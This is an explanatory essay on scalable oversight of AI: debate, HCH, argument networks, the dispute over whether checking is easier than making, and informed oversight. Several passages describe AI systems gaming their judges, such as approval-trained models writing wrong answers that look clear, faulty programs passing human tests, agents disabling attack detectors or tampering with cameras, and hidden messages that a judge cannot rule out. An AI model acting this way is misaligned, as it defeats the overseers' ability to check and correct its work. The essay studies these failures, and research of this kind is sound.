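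Looking up claim 1 works because somebody proved the theorem long ago. If the idea were new, the proposer would have to break claim 1 down too, which is possible in this case. The eigenvalues of $T$ are the solutions of a polynomial equation of degree seven, and the graph of such a polynomial is below zero at one end and above zero at the other, so it must cross zero somewhere. The judge can check these pieces without having thought of them.

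Harth thinks a hierarchy would be better than a list of seven claims. At the top level, the proposer claims only that $T$ has a real eigenvector $v$, and that $T^2+T+I$ multiplies $v$ by some positive number and is therefore not nilpotent. The judge doesn't learn how to construct the number unless the opponent disputes that it exists.

### Which slips matter

Claims 5 and 6 contain a mistake. Harth wrote that a vector is greater than zero, but lists of seven numbers have no such order. If the expression means that all seven entries are positive, it is false for many eigenvectors. The proof only needs the vector to be nonzero. Harth had this right in his original proof and introduced the mistake when he split it into claims.

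Claim 5 also has a gap. Even if it said "not zero" instead of "greater than zero", it wouldn't follow from claims 2 to 4, because all three would still hold if $v$ were zero. The missing fact is in claim 1, which Harth did not list as a premise.

Anyone reading the whole proof will repair both faults almost without noticing. A judge who sees only claim 5 has a harder decision. The claim is wrong if taken literally, so an opponent would do well to pick it, and a correct proof would lose. To forgive the slip, the judge has to look beyond that single step and know that claim 5 supports claim 7, which needs only a nonzero vector.

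The judge also can't simply forgive small slips, because one missing word can do more damage than two meaningless inequalities. Suppose Harth had left the word "real" out of claim 1. The claim would look almost the same and would still be true, since every operator has an eigenvalue once complex numbers are allowed. But some complex values of $\lambda$ make $\lambda^2+\lambda+1$ zero, so claim 4 could fail, and the proof would fail with it.

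Reference works also contain errors. Just below the theorem that the judge needs, the online notes state a companion theorem with the condition $b^2\le 4c$, which should be $b^2<4c$. With $b=c=0$, the operator that sends every point of a line to zero is a counterexample. The theorem about odd dimensions is still true, but a judge who noticed the error next to it would have to work out whether it mattered.

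A judge can avoid such decisions by rejecting any argument that contains a slip and letting the proposer try again. This causes little trouble for a proof, because an exact version exists and a capable proposer can write it. An argument about a transit plan seldom has an exact version. A judge who rejected every loose phrase would reject almost every plan, so somebody has to decide which loose phrases are harmless.

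### Why a tree of people might not find the proof

A judge who can check all seven claims might never have come up with them, and Harth doubts that an HCH tree could come up with such proofs either. He compares H, a person at the top of the tree who has an hour, to D, a person who thinks about the problem alone for a hundred years. Both break the problem into parts. Even someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head splits it into 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. Both choose each new question based on the answers so far, but D can switch between asking and solving millions of times, while H has time for only a few dozen questions. Harth calls this the alternating problem.

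How much it matters depends on how much each answer helps. In Harth's model, a question has a difficulty $d$, and H solves it once H's progress $y$ reaches $d$. If every answer took H the same fraction of the way, hard questions would need no more subquestions than easy ones, which Harth finds absurd. Asking how to make the denominator real nearly finishes the task of rewriting $1/(a+bi)$ as an ordinary complex number, while asking what "nilpotent" means is only a small first step in the exercise about $T$. A question about known gaps between primes would bring H almost no closer to settling Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

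He thinks it more realistic that an answer helps in proportion to what H already understands, because understanding a problem leads to better questions. If $f(t)$ is H's progress after $t$ questions and each answer adds a fraction $c$ of the progress so far, then

$$f(t)=f(t-1)+c\,f(t-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(t)=(1+c)^t$$

when progress starts at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is 0.2 and H has time for 30 questions. H then reaches $1.2^{30}$, or about 237. Harth lets D gain only a thousandth as much from each question, since D has to answer it alone in a few seconds. D still reaches 237 after about 27,000 questions, which at five seconds each takes 38 hours. After 100,000 questions, D is at about 480 million. H can't solve any question with a difficulty above 237, even if every helper answers perfectly.

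Nobody has measured $c$, and the limit depends heavily on it. If $c$ were 0.5, the same 30 questions would take H to about 190,000. Harth calls the model an approximation, since real progress comes in jumps. His argument depends only on H's limit staying fixed while problems keep getting harder.

H could also ask the tree which question to ask next. Harth sees no reason to expect a good answer, because good questions usually come from earlier answers. In one of his examples, a man tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes by assuming that there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. He sees only after thinking about this for a while that he could take any finite set of primes and construct a prime outside it. If finding the right questions is most of the work, asking the tree for them is about as hard as asking it for the solution.

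Harth's other objection, the translation problem, is that H's helpers can pass on what they learn only through text. A helper's team may work for a thousand hours, but H only reads the result and doesn't acquire the skill the team developed. A discovery two levels down may matter more than the question that led to it, yet H sees only the answer to H's own question. Harth says one of the main ideas in his series probably began as a footnote. Text also makes it hard to ask for advice halfway through, since H must first explain everything learned so far.

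A stronger version of HCH lets people go back to the same helper and refer one helper to another. Harth thinks this would restore some of the missing context but solve little else. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to solve the equivalent of a textbook's hardest exercise with such a tree, if nobody in it knew the subject and each person had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said 50 to 60%.

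### When a debater supplies the claims

These objections apply much less to debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In Harth's idealised version, one debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of claims. The other picks a claim, and the first either explains it with another list or stops. When the first debater stops, the judge checks the last claim chosen. He describes this as HCH plus an oracle that supplies the breakdown. The judge never has to learn enough to ask the right question, because a capable debater has already found it.

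Harth made the difference precise. Let $d(s)$ be the difficulty of checking a statement $s$, on a scale where 1 is the hardest the judge can manage. $D_0$ contains every statement with $d(s)\le 1$. $D_1$ also contains everything that a debater can explain using only statements in $D_0$, where an explanation includes the claim that its parts imply the conclusion. $D_2$ extends $D_1$ in the same way, and so on. He proved that if both debaters are perfect and the first makes only true statements, the first can win exactly when the correct answer is in one of these sets. If the judge can check the small claims about $T$ directly, those claims are in $D_0$, the top-level claims that rest on them are in $D_1$, and the full result is in $D_2$. HCH has no such guarantee, since it can fail on a question with an easy explanation if nobody in the tree thinks of it.

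The theorem shows only that an honest debater can win. Harth's argument that a liar must lose is less formal. Any explanation of a false claim must contain something false, so a perfect opponent can keep choosing the false part until the liar has to defend a falsehood simple enough for the judge to check. Real opponents may not be able to find the false part, and Harth was discouraged by a report on debate experiments that suggested this was a serious problem. A weak first debater causes the opposite problem by failing to find an explanation that exists.

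He estimated an 80% chance that debate would not fail for some fundamental reason, but said this figure was inflated because debate might fail for practical reasons before a fundamental flaw had time to show. He gave the idealised version closer to a 60% chance of working out. These are one person's guesses, and he pointed out that nobody can test the second one.

### Are the skills limited?

One of Harth's objections to HCH does carry over to debate. The judge can't learn a skill that takes years to acquire. He replies that following an argument takes only a limited set of skills, however hard the argument was to find. His evidence is formal logic, where a few rules are enough to write out any proof in the system, so someone who has learned them can check every line.

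The exercise about $T$ supports him up to a point. A judge can learn the definition of "nilpotent" in a minute and needs no talent to apply it. But in more advanced mathematics, definitions rest on other definitions many layers deep. A debater could replace each term with its meaning until only basic terms were left, but the claim might then run to many pages, and knowing the rules would not make it readable. So a judge may need only a few skills, but there is no limit to how much they may have to read and remember. Harth's framework can allow for this by giving such claims a high difficulty, but that leaves open how many important claims a judge can evaluate.

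Formal rules also don't cover everything the judge did in the example. The judge can't use them to determine whether a definition matches what the questioner meant, whether a theorem about "odd degree" is the right one, or whether "greater than zero" is a harmless slip. Formal rules cover even less outside mathematics. Checking the method behind a passenger forecast may take the veteran planner's experience, which a debater may not be able to put into a few sentences. Harth's claim is reasonable for proofs, but formal logic is not evidence for it in other fields.

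### Scoring a whole network of steps

Tor Økland Barstad, a software developer, has proposed a way to extend step-by-step checking beyond proofs. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, he imagines an AI that nobody trusts and that works only for a high score:

1. The AI writes an argument as a network. Each piece is either an assumption or one small inference from stated premises, and the conclusion of one piece can be a premise of another.
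2. Separate systems predict how particular people would judge each piece. Would they accept it, how confident would they be, and would they find any of its terms ambiguous?
3. A scoring rule combines these predictions. It can give more weight to people who are hard to fool, mark down long chains, and reject any piece that doesn't fit an approved template.
4. The operators ask for the best possible network for a claim and the best possible one for its opposite. If both score highly, they know that the scoring rule is unreliable.

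The reviewers judge each piece separately and ideally don't know what the whole argument is about. In a network of arguments for P = NP (roughly, that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check), they would judge only whether P = NP follows from the premises in front of them, not whether it is true. Barstad expects that a single small step might take half an hour or more to review. Humans would never review most of the pieces, so he needs the predictions.

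Long networks need very reliable steps. If a conclusion depends on all of 200 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 13%. At 99.9% per step, it is 82%. Barstad suggests simulating many combinations of failed steps to see how often the remaining ones still support the conclusion. A network with several separate routes to its conclusion would support it more often than a single chain would.

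The AI could defend its answer without explaining how it found it. For the Pythagorean theorem, it could write a program that checks proofs, argue step by step that the program is reliable, and then point to the program's output, so the reviewers would never see the geometric idea.

Barstad calls the freedom to argue for contradictory claims "wiggle room". His unfinished draft *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* starts with mathematicians who judge an AI's proofs, then adds safeguards one at a time to reduce wiggle room. The operators could accept only steps that reviewers would be very confident about, then see whether a contradiction takes more steps to build. They could also include small warning signs in the scoring rule. For example, a bad step may fool nearly all careful reviewers but still draw objections from 1% of them, when the usual figure is below 0.1%.

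If the AI produces high-scoring networks for two opposite claims, the operators know that at least one is wrong, though not which. This helps when nobody can check the answer directly. A failure to produce such a pair is harder to interpret. In *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, Barstad acknowledges that a scoring rule can have little wiggle room because it consistently favours wrong conclusions. A rule that gives every network a low score would also pass, so he would measure how many questions a rule can settle. The AI may also not have tried to produce a pair. The test assumes an AI that argues as hard as it can for each side, and Barstad leaves open how to get one.

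The test is much stronger in mathematics than elsewhere. Suppose reviewers can be fooled into accepting a division by zero. An AI can use that one step to prove that 1 = 2, and then anything else, including both sides of any dispute, so even a single weakness may show up as a contradiction. Mistakes about the world do not spread like this. Suppose every reviewer overestimates how quickly passengers can change trains. A network arguing that the northern interchange will cope gets a high score, while one arguing that it will jam gets a low score because its argument needs a figure that the reviewers reject. The test finds no contradiction, and the city builds the wrong interchange. Barstad expects that removing wiggle room may be possible in mathematics and computer science but hard in other fields.

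Barstad's remedy for biased scoring rules is to apply the same test to the rules themselves. Other AIs design the rules, within strict limits on the length of the code and the questions it can use about each step. The operators then check whether two permitted rules, each consistent on its own, support opposite conclusions. Barstad argues that a short rule has no room for a list of favoured answers, and that a rule that fails only in chosen cases is harder to build than one that never fails. This may work against a bias that somebody has inserted on purpose. It does little about mistakes that all the reviewers share, because every permitted rule would pick them up from the same predictions without any extra code.

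To test whether the system accurately predicts people's reactions to steps written by a very capable AI, the operators must show some of those steps to people. Barstad wants to do this as little as possible, since the AI might use the text to manipulate its readers. He suggests testing the predictions mainly on arguments written by humans, but a system that predicts reactions to those arguments well may still be wrong about steps an AI has designed to persuade.

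## The dispute over whether checking is easier than making

Harth's seven claims and Barstad's networks are useful only if people can judge work they could not have produced. Many AI researchers believe they can. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei calls the gap between solving and checking one of the most important ideas in AI. One of his examples is Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, although someone can quickly check that the site works. Jan Leike makes the same point about software in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs when they read code, but if a model points to a line and an input that breaks it, they can easily tell whether the bug is real.

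John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the belief that checking is easier than making is badly mistaken. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he gives Christiano almost no chance of being right about it and traces most of their disagreements to it. If checking is easy, people can hand work to AI systems, including alignment research, and those systems can hand parts of it to others, as in HCH. If checking is hard, each extra layer of delegation adds another chance for bad work to go unnoticed.

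### Problems with cheap checks

Wentworth argues that the belief that checking is easier than making comes from thinking about passwords and equations. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that finding a solution can be much harder than checking it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that P ≠ NP compares the two only for problems whose solutions are already easy to check.

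His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can do this with one line that prints "hello". Judging whether an arbitrary program halts is much harder. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. No program can decide every case correctly. If one could, somebody could write a second program that gives its own code to this decider and then does the opposite of the verdict. The second program would loop forever if the verdict was "halts" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

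The proof rules out a single method that works on every program, but many programs are easy to judge. For instance, a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts. Several people raised this objection in reply to Wentworth. It matters for oversight because a city has to judge only the plan in front of it, not every plan that anyone could write. The halting example disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show that a judge will ever face a hard case.

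A maker who knows something the judge doesn't can easily produce cases that are hard to judge. One reply gives the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying 101 by 103 gives 10,403, and a computer can do the same with primes hundreds of digits long. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to be sure it has exactly two prime factors. But if the maker also provides the two primes, the judge can quickly test that they are prime and multiply them to check the product.

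Another reply concerns how a judge could verify that a plan contains no hidden message. The maker can't supply a proof like the two primes, because no part of an innocent plan proves that a message is absent. A judge of paintings has a similar difficulty recognizing a copy of a picture they have never seen.

Sometimes nobody can write down what the check should be. Wentworth imagines that an AI gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He could not verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the proof starts from the right assumptions about them. More computing power would not help. Splitting the proof into small steps would not help much, since the doubtful part is a premise that only he could confirm.

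### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth thinks that most of the things in his house have serious defects that he didn't notice when he bought them. He has often had a sore neck at a desk and only later realised that the chair and screen were badly placed. Buyers who don't notice a defect don't pay to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it.

Wentworth's main example is a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he describes the top-rated new model on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of five and only four one-star reviews out of 104. It has a single hose. The machine takes in air from the room, moves heat from one part of that air to the other, and blows the hot part outside. Hot outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose, which costs about $20, would let the machine use outdoor air to carry the heat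 away and keep the room's air inside. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem. People feel cold air coming out of the machine and do not connect it with the warm air entering elsewhere.

Christiano replied that the defect was real but much smaller than Wentworth made it sound. Each unit of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to $T_{\text{exhaust}}-T_{\text{inside}}$. The same amount of outdoor air comes in and brings back heat in proportion to $T_{\text{outside}}-T_{\text{inside}}$. The share of the cooling that is lost is therefore

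$$\frac{T_{\text{outside}}-T_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}}-T_{\text{inside}}}.$$

At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano estimated the typical loss at 25 to 30% and thought many buyers would accept it for a machine that is easier to set up.

Buyers would not have learned much about the defect from expert advice. The review site Wirecutter found little difference between one hose and two, but it had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The US Department of Energy based 80% of its efficiency rating on a test in which the outdoor air was just 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so leaks hardly affected the result.

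Wentworth tested his own one-hose air conditioner by adding a second hose made of cardboard. He published his predictions beforehand in *Preregistration* (2022). He was about 90% confident that the second hose would widen the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least half, and his median guess was that the gap would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33 to 43% in typical conditions. Wentworth reported the outcome two months later in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*.

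| | Low fan | High fan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with one hose | 20.6°F | 18.7°F |
| Gap with two hoses | 22.7°F | 22.2°F |
| Increase | 10% | 19% |
| Increase after subtracting the 13.1°F gap with the machine off | 28% | 63% |

Both men's predictions were too high. Wentworth accepted that his had failed but argued that the test had measured the wrong thing. Even with the machine off, the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. He therefore compared the room's temperature on high fan with its temperature when the machine was off. One hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about double, as he had expected.

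He rightly warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the data. He had measured the room with the machine off in the evening, when it was 82°F outside instead of 85 to 88°F, which exaggerates the ratio between the two figures. Subtracting the gaps, as in the last row of the table, roughly corrects for the cooler evening and gives a smaller benefit. Christiano raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40% after taking humidity into account. He had also found two mistakes in his original calculation that happened to cancel out, and he guessed that his reasoning about AI was wrong in many similar ways.

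Two careful people spent hours assessing a portable air conditioner and still did not agree how bad it was, which supports Wentworth's view that quality is hard to judge. But once he had pointed out the missing second hose, anyone could follow the explanation, and shops already sold machines with two. It is harder to say how many buyers would choose one if they understood the difference. One reader found that only three of the 694 portable air conditioners at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. Perhaps people who need cooling for a few days a year are choosing sensibly, or perhaps they don't understand the difference, but we can't tell which from the shop's range.

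Wentworth admitted he had picked the example because it suited him, so even a clear success would have been weak evidence about products in general.

### "Easier" and "easy enough"

Rohin Shah thought the household examples missed the point. The claim is that checking is easier than making, so a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Other readers added that Christiano does not think checking is easy in general. For example, he regards hiring as difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

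Shah is right about the comparison, and the title of Wentworth's halting post invites this reply. But oversight requires that checking be feasible with the time and experts available, and checking can be easier than making without meeting that requirement. Suppose a transit plan took a thousand years of expert work to produce and would take one year to check. Checking is a thousand times easier, but a city with one expert and one month still couldn't do it.

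Readers also pointed out that people can easily check many of the properties they care about. A buyer can test a chair by sitting on it, or a water bottle by filling it, without being able to make either. Wentworth agreed but said these properties are rarely the only ones that matter. If an AI system must have some property for people to survive, and nobody can check that property, then checking all the others will not make the system safe. His candidates for such properties include whether the system is deceiving its operators, whether it is building another AI, and whether its idea of a "human" matches ours in unfamiliar situations. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect. Detecting those would give developers evidence about how often their training produces deceptive systems, and they could then change the training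 or stop.

Whether checking is easier than making also depends on how much of the work the judge must approve. A programmer in the discussion could review a colleague's code much faster than write it, but often couldn't tell whether the feature was the right one to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. It was harder still to judge whether the company should be making that product. Similarly, a judge might confirm that a new station will cost what the plan claims without knowing whether the line should go there.

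Some checks also take too long. One reader suggested giving AI systems work with quick feedback, such as mathematical proofs or code that comes with tests. An engineer with 45 years' experience replied with a list of technologies, including supersonic airliners and zeppelins, whose problems people recognised only after building them, sometimes decades later.

### Sending an answer back

A judge can reject an answer they cannot check. Christiano made this point in a comment on the halting example. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which is easy to do by making one twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. The judge can avoid both by asking for a taller pile.

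The same reply works for programs. A judge who asks for any program that halts might receive one that searches through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. Whether it halts depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, which is a hard question. The judge can reject the program and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter would have the judge demand a proof along with the program, and reject both if the proof is too hard to follow.

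Under this rule, the proposer has to find an answer that is good and that the judge can see is good. The extra requirement adds almost no difficulty for sand and simple programs, but it adds much more when the proposer's advantage is an insight it cannot explain, like the veteran planner's warning about the interchange.

Wentworth objected that the rule works only if the judge can tell which answers are doubtful. An opponent who wants a bad answer to pass will look for a wrong answer that seems perfectly clear, and so fools "not only my verifier, but myself", rather than submit a pile slightly over six inches.

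He thought everyday experience hides this danger because people seldom need to catch everything. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but if reviewers faced execution for missing an error, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if authors faced execution for their errors. He thought a reasonable chance of catching fraud was enough to make delegation work.

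They came closest to a testable disagreement when discussing computer security. Christiano accepted that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. A defender has to search all the code for a weakness that an attacker can hide in one place. But a second AI can do the searching, so a person only has to judge whether the weakness it reports is real. Christiano asked for an example of a weakness that people would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out. He had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful, and thought that laypeople could quickly understand the tricks with an explanation.

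Wentworth replied that such examples could be common without anyone noticing, since by definition people would struggle to recognise them. Christiano had a good answer. In software, someone whose explanation doesn't convince the judge can carry out the attack to show that it works. Researchers can also look for weaknesses that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred, instead of waiting for one that nobody could ever recognise. Wentworth also argued that juries are unreliable, but a jury may go wrong because it misunderstands or ignores the law, so this is weak evidence that jurors can't follow a correct argument.

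Another reader raised a problem that Christiano did not answer. People can fix the flaws a system reports, but when the reports stop, the judge still has to decide whether the work is sound or the system has failed to find or report the remaining flaws.

### Any answer, a helpful answer, and an answer trained to pass

Much of the dispute comes from running together three questions about where an answer comes from.

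If the judge must be able to check any answer, Wentworth is right. The halting problem is undecidable, so no general method can check even whether a program stops. This result has limited consequences, because a judge who may refuse answers doesn't need a method that works on all of them.

If the proposer is trying to help, Christiano is mostly right. A helpful proposer includes the two primes with their product, chooses the program that obviously halts, and tells the buyer about the missing hose without being asked. It may still be unable to put an insight into words, and it can't supply a definition of the customer's values that the customer would recognise as correct. But it can say that it is unsure, and the judge can then decide how much to rely on it.

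Approval-based training produces another kind of proposer, one selected because its answers pass the check. It can mislead the judge without intending to. Air-conditioner companies didn't have to plot against their customers, because the market rewarded machines that seemed to work well, and defects that customers didn't notice did little to reduce sales. Similarly, when the judge sends back unclear answers, the model learns to give answers that look clear, some of which will be wrong in places where the judge doesn't look. Training had moved Wen and colleagues' models toward this behavior, and their faulty programs often passed every test that the human judges wrote.

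Neither Wentworth's argument nor Christiano's settles this case. Wentworth shows that sending answers back is not enough, but he does not show that the remaining flaws are hard to recognise once someone points them out. Christiano's examples suggest that people can often recognise them, but they come from short programs written by people, with the trick already explained. His argument also requires a second system that can find the flaw and has an incentive to report it.

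The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure would do. Suppose a judge, with all available help, has a 90% chance of catching each seriously flawed plan. If the judge reviews ten such plans and the chances are independent, the probability of catching all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A city could accept those odds if the flaws were overpriced stations, since it would catch most of them and could renegotiate with the contractors, but not if a flaw might flood a tunnel with passengers inside.

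## Whether a judge must know what the proposer knows

Someone can point out a flaw to a judge only if they know about it and can put it into words. A proposer that relies on intuition may know things it can't put into words, and a proposer trained for approval may have no reason to try. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) discusses this problem using the example of the mathematician Ramanujan, whom Shah also cited. Zhu accepted that reasoning spelled out in words is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He believed, though he said he might be wrong, that Christiano's programme needed to reproduce the intuitions as well as verify the results.

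### The house in Louvain

Zhu's example is a puzzle about a man who lives on a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of his have the same sum as those to the right. If the street has between 50 and 500 houses, how many are there, and which one is his? *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions*, in the magazine *Bhavana*, traces the puzzle to the December 1914 issue of London's *Strand Magazine*.

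P. C. Mahalanobis, a student at Cambridge, found the answer by trial and error in a few minutes and read the puzzle to his friend Ramanujan. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to his mind.

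The connection takes some algebra to see. If the man lives at number x, the numbers to his left add up to $x(x-1)/2$, and those to his right add up to $n(n+1)/2-x(x+1)/2$. The two are equal when $n(n+1)/2=x^2$, which is the same as

$$m^2-2y^2=1,\qquad\text{with } m=2n+1 \text{ and } y=2x.$$

So $m/y$ must be very close to the square root of 2, which has the continued fraction

$$\sqrt2=1+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cdots}}}$$

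Cutting this continued fraction off after one term, then two, and so on gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70 and so forth. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. We can't tell from Mahalanobis's story which continued fraction Ramanujan dictated, but this one contains all the answers.

| Fraction m/y | Houses on the street, n | The man's house, x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
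| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses has the right length. Anyone can check this answer by adding, since the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both come to 20,706. The general claim takes slightly more work. If m and y solve the equation, then so do $3m+4y$ and $2m+3y$, because

$$(3m+4y)^2-2(2m+3y)^2=m^2-2y^2.$$

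This rule leads from each row of the table to the next. Running it backwards turns any solution into a smaller one, and repeating this eventually reaches the first row, so the table contains every solution. A judge can follow this argument with school algebra, without considering why someone would think of a continued fraction.

Zhu had in mind a larger example of the same pattern, the work of Ramanujan. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. But as far as Zhu knew, no later mathematician has reasoned the way Ramanujan did.

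### Actions that look fine

Zhu's doubt matters because a judge who trains an AI agent mostly has to grade actions, and whether an action is good may depend on something that only the agent knows. The doubt would not matter much if Christiano's programme only had to check theorems, since a theorem is true or false whatever its discoverer knew.

Whether a judge must know what the proposer knows is the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A takes an action y and receives a reward $B(y)$, and B wants A to do as well as it can on the real goal, $U(y)$. This works if $B(y)$ is the best estimate of $U(y)$ that even someone who knows everything A knows could make, because A then can't expect to gain by choosing an action that B overrates. But B can be smarter than A in general and still know less about the particular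 action A chose.

In Christiano's first example, an agent that has to draw an original picture copies an existing one and makes a few changes. The agent needed only one picture, but to be sure the drawing is original, a judge has to consider every picture it could have come from. If the agent looked up its source while it worked, the designers can show the judge what it looked at. If it memorised the source during training, the copy is stored in the network's weights, and there may be no single moment of copying to show.

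In his other example, an agent defends a computer system against attackers. The judge can see every bit the agent sends, but can learn almost nothing from them without understanding what the receiving program will do with them. Suppose the judge gives a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent can earn it by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later described the same problem with cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's predictions take the tampering into account, but the people looking at the pictures do not know about it.

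More information would help a judge evaluate the drawing, since a judge who sees the source next to the copy can compare them. In the computer case, the judge may have all the information and still not understand it.

### A judge who knows everything the agent knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to describe a judge without this problem. The judge should be better informed than the agent about everything the agent could be said to believe. The agent's own answers are a poor guide to its beliefs, because it may answer dishonestly or not at all. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of reading beliefs from its behaviour or workings. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number had been composite. It is reasonable to say the program knows the number is prime. It would be unreasonable to say a program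 that answers "yes" to everything knows Fermat's Last Theorem, because the knowledge comes from whoever interprets the "yes".

Christiano calls one set of beliefs better informed than another if you would always trust it over the other. Let $E$ stand for your own expectations, $E^1$ for the judge's and $E^2$ for the agent's. The judge's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every quantity X and any simple fact $\Phi$ you might learn about $E^1$ and $E^2$,

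$$E[X\mid\Phi]=E\bigl[E^1[X]\mid\Phi\bigr].$$

A judge epistemically dominates an agent if learning the agent's beliefs, on any question and under any reasonable reading of those beliefs, would not move you away from the judge's answer. For example, suppose the judge expects 4,000 passengers to use the northern interchange each hour and the agent expects 6,000. If your best guess is still 4,000 after hearing both numbers, you trust the judge over the agent on this question. Moving to 5,000 would mean you think the agent may know something that the judge missed.

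No single judge can epistemically dominate every possible agent, since someone can always build a more sophisticated agent. Christiano instead wants a method that produces a judge for each agent. He calls a method ascription universal if, for every computation C, it produces a judge A[C] that epistemically dominates C. He hopes that A[C] needs only slightly more resources than C. For example, a tree of people with a budget of kn steps might dominate any such tree with a budget of n steps, for some fixed number k.

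A judge like this would solve informed oversight. The judge rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be. If the agent picks one plan over another to get the higher reward, the judge must expect that plan to be better. We trust the judge over the agent, so we expect the same, and nothing the agent secretly knows should change our minds.

Christiano acknowledged that the definition is loose in places. He had no precise rule for what counts as a reasonable way of reading beliefs. Dominance also depends on who is trusting the judge. If Alice judges a debate, Bob can't regard the result as universal unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. A city council could therefore be satisfied with a judge that an experienced tunnel engineer would have good reason to doubt.

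### The argument for rebuilding the insight

A judge that ignored reasoning it couldn't follow would miss some conclusions we have good reason to believe, as *Towards formalizing universality* explains. Suppose a computer searches through many simple programs, finds one that labels a set of training pictures correctly, and runs it on a new picture. Even if nobody knows why the program works, its success on the training pictures is a reason to believe its label for the new one.

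Suppose the proposer is an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did, rather than the picture program. Besides its finished results, it has hunches about unproved statements, and its record makes those hunches worth believing. To dominate the prover, the judge has to know what the hunches are and how far to trust them.

In a comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Dai guessed that the tree of people would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He thought this might be possible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. For instance, the prover might rely on a rough method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The people would then need a good theory of how to assign those probabilities before they could understand what the prover was doing.

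If the prover runs for a million steps and k is 10, the judge has ten million steps. If understanding a computation takes the square of the steps needed to run it, the judge needs a trillion, which is 100,000 times as many as it has. The square is only an illustration, and Dai thought the number of steps needed could grow faster than any fixed power. Christiano pointed out that trainers can still use a judge that needs ten times as much computation as the agent if they grade fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions. In the illustration, though, the judge needs a million times as much computation as the prover, so they could grade fewer than one action in a million.

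Dai also argued that if the judge understands everything the model does, training amounts to writing a program by making many small improvements to it. Such a judge could probably write the program more efficiently by ordinary means. Amplification would then be a slow kind of programming, unlikely to keep up with developers who let their models learn things that nobody understands.

### Facts and workings

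Christiano replied that the judge needs to know which facts the model "knows", which is less than understanding everything the model does. His example was linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data. He said that a linear regression probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, yet running one is far easier than designing the same model by hand.

Suppose a planner has records from 500 bus stops and wants to predict each stop's ridership from its distance to the centre and its number of buses per hour. A computer finds the starting value and the weight for each factor that best fit the records. The planner couldn't have guessed these numbers, but she can understand them. One weight is the number of riders a stop loses with each kilometre from the centre, and the other is the number it gains with each extra bus per hour. She can judge the predictions without following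 the calculation that produced the weights.

The example shows that a model can be hard to find even when the information in it is easy to understand. But the planner chose the two factors and already knows what they mean. A large neural network has billions of unlabeled numbers, and the information it has learned may be spread across many of them. Dai's worry therefore still applies in a weaker form, because someone has to work out what the numbers stand for.

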